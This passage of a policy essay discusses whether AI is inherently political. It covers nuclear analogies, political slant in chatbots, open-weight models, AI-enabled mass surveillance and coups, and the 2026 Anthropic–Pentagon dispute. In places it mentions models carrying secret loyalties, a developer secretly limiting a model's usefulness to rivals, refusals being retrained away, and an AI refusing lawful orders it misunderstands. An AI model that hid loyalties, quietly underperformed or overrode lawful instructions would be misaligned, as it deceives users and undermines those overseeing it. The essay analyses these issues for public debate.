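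Nuclear technology had the same two properties in 1946, when the Baruch Plan failed, so the theory can explain why inspections were acceptable in 1968 but not why it took 22 years to agree on them. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that politics matters too and say they are isolating the effect of technology.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that inspections could help an enemy find nuclear targets, but they consider the risk manageable because inspections would not expose the rest of a country's armed forces. Iran's government may disagree, because its enemies have bombed its nuclear plants twice. Iran declared the Isfahan plant one day before the first attack. The timing does not prove that Israel used the declaration to choose its targets, but it does little to encourage Iranian officials to declare another plant.

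Knives would belong with drones and cyber weapons in the table, since they are in every kitchen and a fighting knife looks much like a carving knife. A treaty limiting knives would be impossible to verify, but states don't need one. Widespread civilian use and the similarity between civilian and military versions are a problem only when a technology is dangerous enough that states want to limit it, as Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be.

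### Did plutonium cost people their freedom?

Plutonium might also change how a country polices its people. In the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to let power companies recycle the plutonium in their used fuel. Environmental Action's *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974) warned that the security this required could lead to unprecedented restrictions on civil liberties. Ayres's *Policing Plutonium* (1975) examined how American law would respond.

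Used fuel is so radioactive that thieves would need massive lead containers to handle it. Recycling removes that protection by separating out the plutonium, which one person could carry in a light, airtight container. The commission's accounting rules allowed an error of 0.5 per cent, so a careful employee might gradually take enough for a bomb before anyone noticed. Ayres expected the government to respond with informers, telephone taps and background checks on workers. If somebody did steal plutonium, he expected searches of whole neighbourhoods or cities, and possibly martial law.

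He thought the courts would allow most of this, since a judge who refused might be responsible for the loss of a city. Americans should therefore weigh the loss of liberty before they began recycling, because each measure would seem compelling afterwards. Some employers were already intrusive. Kerr-McGee had made workers at a nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma take lie detector tests, with questions about whether they belonged to the union, talked to reporters or had affairs with colleagues.

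Winner used this forecast as an especially vivid example of how a technology could change public life beyond its own workforce. In his terms, recycling would impose external as well as internal conditions.

The United States never carried out the experiment. President Carter put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely in 1977, mainly because he feared it would spread nuclear weapons, and the industry did not revive after President Reagan lifted the ban. But France, Germany, Belgium, Switzerland and Japan went on to use recycled plutonium in power reactors. France has done so since 1987. Lorries there carry plutonium about 1,000 kilometres from a reprocessing plant in Normandy to a fuel factory in the south.

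Events in several of these countries provide some evidence for Ayres. In 1976 West Germany's domestic intelligence service broke into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at a company developing a plutonium-fuelled reactor, and planted a microphone. It wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists. After Greenpeace activists blocked a French plutonium lorry in 2003, the government made information about how such shipments were protected a defence secret. Britain, which separated plutonium but mostly stored it, passed a law in 1976 that let the police guarding it carry guns, although most British police do not.

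None of these countries has used plutonium to justify martial law or searches of whole cities. When the press revealed the bugging of Traube, the scandal helped end the interior minister's career. Japan separated plutonium for decades without formal background checks on its nuclear workers. All five recycling countries remain democracies, and their citizens are not obviously less free than people in neighbouring countries that use nuclear power without recycling. This is strong evidence against the claim that a country cannot recycle plutonium without giving up ordinary freedoms. It does not rule out the weaker claim that plutonium makes governments more secretive and more suspicious of the people who work with it.

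Ayres's worst predictions were about what would follow a theft, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has stolen enough plutonium for a bomb from a civil recycling programme. *The Civil Liberties Implications of a Nuclear Emergency* warns that even a temporary emergency could set precedents for later governments and create public demand for stronger powers. This is plausible, because after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the American government greatly expanded secret surveillance, including telephone taps without warrants, even though the attackers had used knives and airliners and the country had no commercial plutonium recycling.

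## Which political features of AI are fixed and which are chosen

The overlap between reactor fuel and bomb material comes from physics, so no government can remove it by choosing another design. By contrast, a company can change what its language model says about politics with a modest amount of extra training. The authority needed to run AI and the cost of building it are harder to change, and some writers think AI strengthens central power no matter who designs or owns it.

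### Political slant in language models

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six AI models more than two dozen political questions and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether the answers gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that most of the models leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments: 80 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 7 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave both sides in all its other answers.

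Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use Claude, which usually has more room to add context. The test's 30-word limit may well exaggerate a slant. But Gemini nearly always included both sides under the same limit, so the limit doesn't explain why the models differ.

Some owners have failed to get the slant they wanted. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles, but Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same text as its competitors, or on their outputs. If so, nobody at the company chose its initial slant. Owners can still intervene on particular subjects. Grok's answer on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Elon Musk's public position. Brookings tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed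 much as politics shifted in Washington.

*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) investigated when a slant enters a model by comparing seven "base" models, which had only learned to predict text, with the finished chat versions from the same developers. The researchers described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked each model which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's base model was close to neutral about China, but its chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1.

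In six of the seven pairs, the later training moved the model towards the side associated with its developer's country or region. Six out of seven could easily be luck, and the result is statistically significant only if one also counts the size of each shift. Only one Chinese model, Alibaba's, ended up clearly favouring China. Still, the test shows that a developer can create a strong national preference in later training, perhaps without meaning to. The models were small and the test was about foreign affairs, so it doesn't show where the left-leaning answers in the Post's test came from.

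Developers can also reduce a slant. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models matching requests about opposing subjects, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism. They scored how evenly each model treated the two sides and how much real help it gave. Both scores matter because a model can look balanced by refusing everything, or helpful by agreeing with whatever the user wants. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised a small open-weight model's balance score from 21 to 62 per cent and its helpfulness score from 52 to 95 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored 38 and 76 per cent. The judges were AI models, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, but the size of the improvement suggests that the slant was not a necessary feature of the model.

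Even a balanced model reflects political choices. Gemini was the only model in the Post's test to offer an argument for conquering new territory by force. Somebody at Google had to decide that the model should present both sides of that question, or had to adopt a general rule that produced this result. Every model a company releases has some default, but the company chooses which one, and in Winner's terms that choice is politics by design.

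Longo and Kudina (2026) argue in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* that political meaning arises when people interpret, dispute and share what a model produces, so it is a mistake to look for a model's politics inside the model. Uber drivers, for instance, have learned to game the company's pricing without seeing the algorithm. This is a good reason not to expect too much from publishing code. But Phan and colleagues found a slant that appears only when someone compares many paired answers, so users are unlikely to notice it in any single answer and therefore can't dispute it.

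### Who writes the rules

Several companies now set out in writing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model to have and says that the document "directly shapes Claude's behavior". One passage, quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks.

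This rule is explicitly political, and a company could have written a different one. Anthropic has already rewritten the document once. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the current version never uses the term "human rights". The current version does cover some of the same subjects, including privacy and political freedom.

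The public has had a small part in this work. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about its rules, the Model Spec, and changed some of them where public opinion differed. The company kept the final decision and rejected other proposals, including one for custom political content, as too risky, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026).

Lawfare asks where a company gets the authority to issue something called a constitution. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes that a political community should adopt the rules in public, publish its reasons and amend the rules through public procedures. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, fears that governments would abuse the power to set such rules. He prefers an idea he heard from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies write different constitutions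 and users choose among them. That works only if users have several good models to choose from, which depends on the resources needed to build and run one.

### Running a model and building one

One person can run an AI model without anybody's permission or help, just as one person can use a knife. Bladon and Bent ran all fourteen of their models on a single gaming graphics card. The researcher Colin Raffel points to an open-weight model that runs at useful speed on a laptop and scores about as well on one widely used index as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading commercial model from September 2025.

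The largest open-weight models need more hardware. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte each, the parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes, as much memory as 58 of Bladon and Bent's graphics cards. A university or a medium-sized company could afford the hardware, but few households could.

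Open-weight models let people run AI independently but do little to encourage it, and many people who could run their own model will choose not to. Stanley (2025), in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, compares this to email. Anyone can set up a mail server, but most people use Gmail or another big service because it is easier.

Training a frontier model, by contrast, requires thousands of chips to work through the same computation together for weeks, and engineers have to agree on the data, the design and the schedule. This resembles Engels's cotton mill, where the work required common decisions but did not determine who had to make them. Similarly, American corporations and Chinese start-ups have both trained very capable models.

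Training a useful AI model doesn't require private owners. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders describe Apertus, a model that Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres built on existing public computers. Apertus is weaker evidence that frontier models can be built without private owners, because it is far less capable than they are. A redesign might also reduce the need to concentrate computers in one place, since researchers are learning to spread training across distant computers, but nobody has yet built a frontier model that way.

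Current AI models do not let one person do as much harm as an unauthorised nuclear launch, though the harm they allow is growing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. If a later open-weight model allowed something much worse, its developer could not impose a chain of command afterwards, because the weights would already be on other people's computers. The decision about who controls an AI model therefore comes mostly before release.

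### Tanks or muskets

In 2025, Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, proposed judging whether language models are more like tanks or muskets by watching three things: whether training remained "big science" on the scale of the Manhattan Project, whether people could run the models they wanted on their own hardware, and whether open models stayed healthy.

In *Will Giant Companies Always Have a Monopoly on Top AI Models?*, Stanley (2025) was fairly hopeful about training and expected the ability to train top models to spread more widely. He noted that GPT-4 had reportedly cost more than $100 million and used 25,000 specialised chips, but that making models bigger seemed to be bringing smaller and smaller gains.

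Part of this was right. Epoch AI publishes estimates of the computation behind various models, along with scores on a general index of ability:

| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (closed) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

It has clearly become much cheaper to match a level of AI performance that another developer reached first. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 about six months later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation, and little more than a quarter of what GPT-4 had needed. Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 figure speculative, and the comparison leaves out experiments and salaries. Later developers may also save effort by learning from the leaders' methods and outputs.

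Building leading AI models has become more expensive. Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, more than ten times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money, and much of it went into data centres for AI. Models have also kept improving. By April 2026 a version of GPT-5.5 had reached 159 on Epoch AI's index, and stronger models have followed.

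Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI put the gap at four months on its general index in May, and at six to seven months for cyber security in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be a better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

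How much a few months matters depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured ability by the length of task a model can complete, which had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models, with open ones 4.4 months behind:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

The best closed models could therefore handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. That difference would matter little to a reporter searching government documents, but it could decide a contest between two companies or two armies.

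Price no longer clearly favours open models. In September Mozilla described the best open model as three points behind the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), an analysis by the software company Village, estimated that an open-weight model was the best buy at 41 per cent of budgets in June but only 3 per cent by the end of October, after OpenAI released cheaper models. Open models have gained and lost the lead on value before, so this could change again. The analysis used hosted-service prices, and running an open model on one's own hardware may cost less.

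Stanley's three indicators now look roughly like this:

| Indicator | Stanley in 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Spreading beyond a few giant companies | Catching up is cheap, but leading costs more than ever |
| Local hardware | Useful models run on laptops, the best in the cloud | The same, though laptop models now do what leading models did about a year ago |
| Open models | Closing the gap, with Chinese developers prominent | A few months behind, and still mostly Chinese |

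The last row does not show that users of open models still depend on a small number of developers. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to many different models. In August, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on it were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. None of the sixteen open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full recipe for its training data. Users can copy and adapt these models. Stanley (2025), *Open vs. Closed*, gives the example of the search company Perplexity, which retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship. But users could not build the next model themselves if the developers stopped publishing.

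Muskets were cheap to make and own, but an open-weight model costs a great deal to make and almost nothing to copy, a combination Orwell's rule doesn't cover. Who has power over AI therefore depends on whether those who can afford to train models decide to give them away. Governments and companies can change that decision much more easily than they can change the cost of a tank.

### Reading every camera

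Patel doubts that spreading AI widely would protect people from their governments. He thinks AI favours mass surveillance whoever builds it, because it removes the need for people to watch the screens. He estimates what it would cost to have an open model look at every security camera in the United States, assuming 100 million cameras, one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and 10 cents per million tokens:

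- frames per camera per year: 31,536,000 seconds ÷ 10 ≈ 3.15 million
- tokens per camera: 3.15 million × 1,000 = 3.15 billion
- cost per camera: 3,150 × $0.10 = $315
- cost of all cameras: 100 million × $315 = $31.5 billion

That is about $90 a year for each American, less than the $140 per person that Bostrom estimated for his system of wearable cameras. If people did the watching instead, with each monitoring 50 cameras, the government would need two million on duty at any moment, or about 8.4 million employees working 40 hours a week. That is roughly ten times the number of police officers in the country.

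Most of Patel's inputs are reasonable. The research firm IHS Markit forecast that the United States would have about 85 million cameras by 2021. Inferse's *Open-Weight Models in 2026* lists open models at $0.10 and $0.14 per million input tokens, and the higher price would raise the total to $44 billion. The model would also have to produce output, and writing 50 tokens about each frame, at four times the input price, would raise the cost by a fifth. One frame every ten seconds could miss a quick exchange between two people, but one every second would cost $315 billion. Simple software could save a lot of money in places such as empty car parks by skipping frames in which nothing moves.

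He also expects the price to fall tenfold each year. Mozilla's figures suggest a slower decline of roughly threefold a year, with the price of a model as good as GPT-4 falling about 60-fold in 45 months. Village found a much faster fall for newer abilities, with the cost of a task dropping from 79 cents with GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 2 cents by October 2026. Even at Mozilla's slower rate, Patel's $31.5 billion would shrink to about $390 million by 2030, which any American government could afford.

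The larger omissions concern obtaining and storing the footage, not the price of AI. Most of these cameras belong to shops, offices and households, and many save their footage to a recorder on site. A government would have to get the owners' consent or force them to connect their cameras, and then pay to transmit and store the footage.

At this rate the system would examine about 315 trillion frames a year. If it raised a false alarm on one frame in a million, officers would also face more than 860,000 false alarms a day. That would make it a poor way to catch every dangerous person, which is the purpose of Bostrom's system. It would be much easier for a government to follow a few thousand journalists or protest leaders.

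American law protects personal data less than many people assume. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone-location history, but government agencies can buy a good deal of similar data from brokers. Because of that ruling, Patel's claim that the Fourth Amendment does not cover data people share with banks, phone companies or email providers is too strong.

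Patel's argument is a particular problem for anyone who hopes that open models will keep power dispersed. He points out that if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to help with mass surveillance, the government could wait a year and use an open model instead. A reporter can use the same model to search government records, but doesn't have the cameras or the power to arrest anyone. Patel describes AI as giving everybody "more leverage on whatever assets and authority they currently have".

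This makes AI at most strongly compatible with central power. The falling price of attention is nearly fixed, because no single company or country can stop it. Access to the cameras depends on law, and Patel himself hopes that laws and norms will prevent mass surveillance. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to compare many countries that have the technology, but most governments have not had it for long.

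### Ruling without people's cooperation

Rulers need people to carry out orders as well as to watch the population. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need has protected societies from small groups that want to seize power, and that AI could remove it. Their reasoning runs like this:

1. Anyone who seizes or keeps power illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate.
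2. Some of these people may refuse, and a leader who expects refusals may not try.
3. Advanced AI could eventually do much of their work.
4. Whoever controls the AI could make it loyal to one person.
5. That person would then need far fewer people to agree.

They also worry that a developer could train secret loyalties into a system that other people later buy and trust, and that a leader could get exclusive access to more powerful AI than anyone else has.

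Patel gives two examples of why refusal has mattered. In November 1989, East German border guards in Berlin let the crowds through instead of shooting. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer at an early-warning station, judged that a report of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Patel expects that within 20 years, 99 per cent of the workforce, including soldiers and police, will be AI systems that might never refuse anything.

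That forecast is very bold, but the argument holds without it. A leader who could replace only the secret police and the tax office with AI would already depend on fewer people. Scarry made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons, but a leader can't use those to collect taxes or run a city. If Davidson and colleagues are right, AI would reduce the number of people a leader needs to govern a country, as nuclear weapons did for destroying one.

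Oil wealth is a rough precedent for rulers needing less from the population. Governments with large oil revenues can tax less, and many have been autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. A technology that makes rulers less dependent on their subjects may do the most damage where institutions are already weak.

The fourth step in the argument is a design choice. A developer can train a model to refuse illegal orders, as Anthropic's constitution requires, and Davidson and colleagues want governments and companies to adopt such rules and to check models for hidden loyalties. But anyone who controls the weights can usually train the refusals away, and can do so faster than an army could retrain its conscripts. Perplexity used this power admirably when it removed censorship from R1, but a dictator's engineers could use the same methods to remove a model's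 refusals to assist a coup. Protecting the design choice therefore requires rules about who may retrain a model and who checks the result.

### Slow adoption and better owners

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect all this to happen much more slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish improvements in AI from its adoption, which depends on how fast organisations can change. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they first had to rearrange their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting AI to a few trusted companies for safety would itself concentrate power.

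The rapid progress of AI models since then does not refute them, because their claim is about adoption. That claim is a good reply to the idea that machines will soon replace whole armies and civil services, since a ruler who dismissed experienced officers in favour of untested systems would be taking a serious risk. It is less convincing about cameras, because one government agency could build a surveillance system and use it on everyone without the technology having to spread through the economy.

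Schneier and Sanders gave a different reply in August 2026, arguing that people often blame AI for problems its owners cause. The same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or managers could use it to give one doctor five times as many patients and dismiss the other four. They add that nothing in the technology requires companies to keep retraining the largest possible models, and they cite Apertus as evidence that people can build AI for the public.

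This is persuasive about jobs, energy and profits, where different owners would probably behave differently. It does not answer Patel, whose argument does not depend on private ownership. A police ministry could use a publicly owned model to monitor the cameras just as cheaply. Public ownership might even make this easier, since the government would not have to overcome a company's objections. A limit on the government, such as a warrant requirement that courts enforce, would help.

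### Whether AI is still a tool

People who call AI a tool usually mean that humans remain in charge of it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said AI is "not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, answers that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on its own conduct, which she says current machines cannot do. She thinks calling AI an agent or a collaborator draws attention away from the people who design and control it.

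She is right about blame. If a company's AI system breaks the law, the people who built and deployed it should answer for it, much as Verbeek held the gunman responsible and not the pistol. But the political question doesn't depend on whether AI has intentions. Programmers use "agent" in a weaker sense, for software that is given a goal and chooses its own steps. Mozilla reports that closed models can complete tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours. Someone has to swing a hammer for every blow, but one person can start thousands of long tasks with agents and check only the results, or nothing at all.

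Chomsky's comparison therefore fails for AI agents in one important respect. A torturer with a hammer can hurt only one victim at a time, so a government that wants to hurt thousands has to find many torturers. An agent that always obeys would be a very good tool in Margaryan's sense, but also the kind of worker Patel fears. Anthropic deliberately makes Claude less of a tool by instructing it to refuse some orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* observes that people normally grant conscientious objection only to those with real moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. But an AI system that can reject an order to attack protesters might also reject a lawful order that it misunderstands. Developers have to decide how often they will accept each kind of mistake, obeying a wrongful order or refusing a lawful one.

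## Whether governments should treat AI as a weapon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in public over who decides what the military may do with an AI model. Several writers then asked why a private company should control such a powerful technology, since no private company may own a nuclear weapon.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance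 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines kill without a person making the decision.

That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written to address the kinds of surveillance AI made possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

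On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that many of the department's other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a legal category meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential to it.

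Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He signed the formal designation on 3 March, but the next morning the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

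The department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for the company on almost every claim in August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining justification was its distrust of the company. Lin also said that the department was free to choose its own suppliers.

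In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled for the department by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The law covers suppliers that might "manipulate" a system, and the judges disagreed over whether that word implies bad intentions. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that the risk depended on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that an ordinary licence condition could now make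 a supplier count as a security risk.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has been replacing Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported on 10 September that the Pentagon's technology chief said 90 per cent of the classified AI work had already moved off Anthropic. The rest was due to move by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

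### What each side thought it was arguing about

The Pentagon treated Claude as equipment. On this view, a company that sells rifles does not get to choose the targets, and the law already sets all the limits the military needs. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks that if the military depends on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses, the supplier creates operational uncertainty.

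As an example of this uncertainty, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the two rules. No commander would want to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond the usage rules.

Anthropic treated Claude as an unfinished technology that changes what a government can do. It objected to autonomous weapons mostly over reliability, so a better model might resolve that objection. Its objection to mass surveillance would grow stronger as models improved, even if there were a promise to obey laws written before AI.

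Dwarkesh Patel adds that governments interpret the law in their own favour. Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The agency relied on a law that allowed it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, reasoning that some might become useful later. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" may therefore be accepting uses it would not recognise as lawful.

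The appeals court's worry about manipulation is more plausible for future models than for those the military already has. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems, or see what people ask it. The two restrictions were contractual, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. But it could train the next version to refuse more requests, and the department would have to discover this in testing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* cites a later episode that makes the worry more reasonable. When Anthropic released its model Fable, it said it would secretly limit the model's usefulness to people developing rival AI systems. It soon changed the policy so that users would be told.

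Unpredictability is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, but the models that are replacing Claude are black boxes too.

### Thompson's nuclear analogy

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued in March that the details of the contract mattered much less than the power at stake. Gruber (2026) and Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quote long passages from his essay, *Anthropic and Alignment*. His argument runs like this:

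1. Relations between states ultimately depend on power. The United States can bomb Iran, for example, but it cannot bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
2. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so, as Amodei himself has often suggested.
3. A company that controls such a technology and sets terms for the military is building a power base that could rival the state.
4. No state will tolerate a rival of this kind.
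5. Conflict is therefore inevitable. Either the company accepts a subordinate position, or the government destroys it or removes its chief executive.

Thompson offers this mainly as a description of how states behave. If a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms, he writes, the United States "would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". But he also says that elected officials should decide how the country uses its military power, since nobody elected Amodei. Readers responded mostly to this moral claim. The journalist Nilay Patel called the essay a case for fascism, while Gruber called it a case against rule by corporations.

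The second premise is the least certain. Thompson concedes that current models are obviously not powerful enough to rival the US military, so his argument is about where AI is heading. Amodei was also making a narrower point when he said in January that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (Derek Thompson, 2026, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*). Someone can believe that a hostile government should not get a technology without believing that their own government should have unlimited use of it.

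For the same reason, the February dispute is poor evidence for the theory. If Claude was not yet a rival source of power, the government must have threatened Anthropic for some other reason, and Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic. An event in June fits Thompson's account better, because officials were apparently worried about what a model could do. The government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but it thought the method exposed only minor weaknesses. It had to disable both models for every customer, although Fable later came back.

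A company's refusal to supply a service also differs from an attempt to control an army. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plutonium plant for the Manhattan Project, then gave up the work in 1946. The government gave the plant to General Electric and didn't destroy DuPont. The case doesn't refute Thompson's fourth premise, because DuPont had not tried to keep the plutonium or decide how the military could use it. But it shows that even a nuclear state can let a company quit if someone else will do the job.

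### Industrialisation and other suppliers

Dwarkesh Patel rejects the nuclear analogy. A nuclear bomb does one thing, he writes, while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed nearly every part of the economy. He adds that industrialisation also produced bombers and chemical weapons, and that free societies responded by restricting those weapons rather than giving their governments absolute control over every factory.

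Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made a similar comparison when Derek Thompson asked him why private companies should be allowed to build something they liken to a nuclear weapon. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said companies should work with governments to find the dangerous products and keep them off the market. Anthropic had worked with the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons to test what its models knew about nuclear technology.

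These comparisons explain why a government should not own or command every use of AI, but they don't show that it should leave the companies alone. If a real factory made nuclear weapons alongside its scooters, inspectors would be there every day. Patel also overstates how free manufacturers were. In February 1942 the American government stopped civilian car production so that factories could make tanks, aircraft and other military equipment. His history is more accurate about peacetime, and about the need for legal limits even during a war. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

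Patel's second reason is that several companies make comparable models. A government facing the only maker of nuclear weapons could not go elsewhere, but the Pentagon could sign a contract with one of Anthropic's competitors. The Pentagon replaced Claude quickly, which supports his point. Hegseth also said it had many other vendors, which makes it hard to argue that the military had to coerce Anthropic.

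The suppliers of the most capable models may be less interchangeable, however. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual abilities in cyber security. White House officials were soon discussing how to work with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Patel accepts that his second reply depends on competition. He agrees that if a single organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it should not be a private company. His disagreement with Thompson is therefore partly about how many companies will keep making models close to the best.

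He also thinks the Pentagon had a good reason not to sign Anthropic's contract. He imagines Elon Musk offering the military his satellite internet service, Starlink, while reserving the right to cancel if Musk decided Congress had not authorised a war. No military could safely rely on a service with that condition. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, likewise thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and given its reasons. But both object to the government's attempt to ruin a company for declining its terms, which Ball sees as an attack on private property.

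Patel wants governments to ban specific harmful uses of AI, such as cyber attacks, which are already unacceptable when people carry them out. He also wants laws to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance. An advantage of banning only specific uses is that a hospital or a school could still use the same model without permission.

A ban on harmful uses is enough for knives, but for a weapon that could kill millions of people in one attack, the ban would need to be backed by controls that apply before any attack, such as checks on who can order certain biological materials or tests of a model before release. The ban on government surveillance would rely on officials of the same government it is supposed to restrain, so much would depend on independent courts and on people finding out what the agencies were doing.

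### Smith's case for regulation

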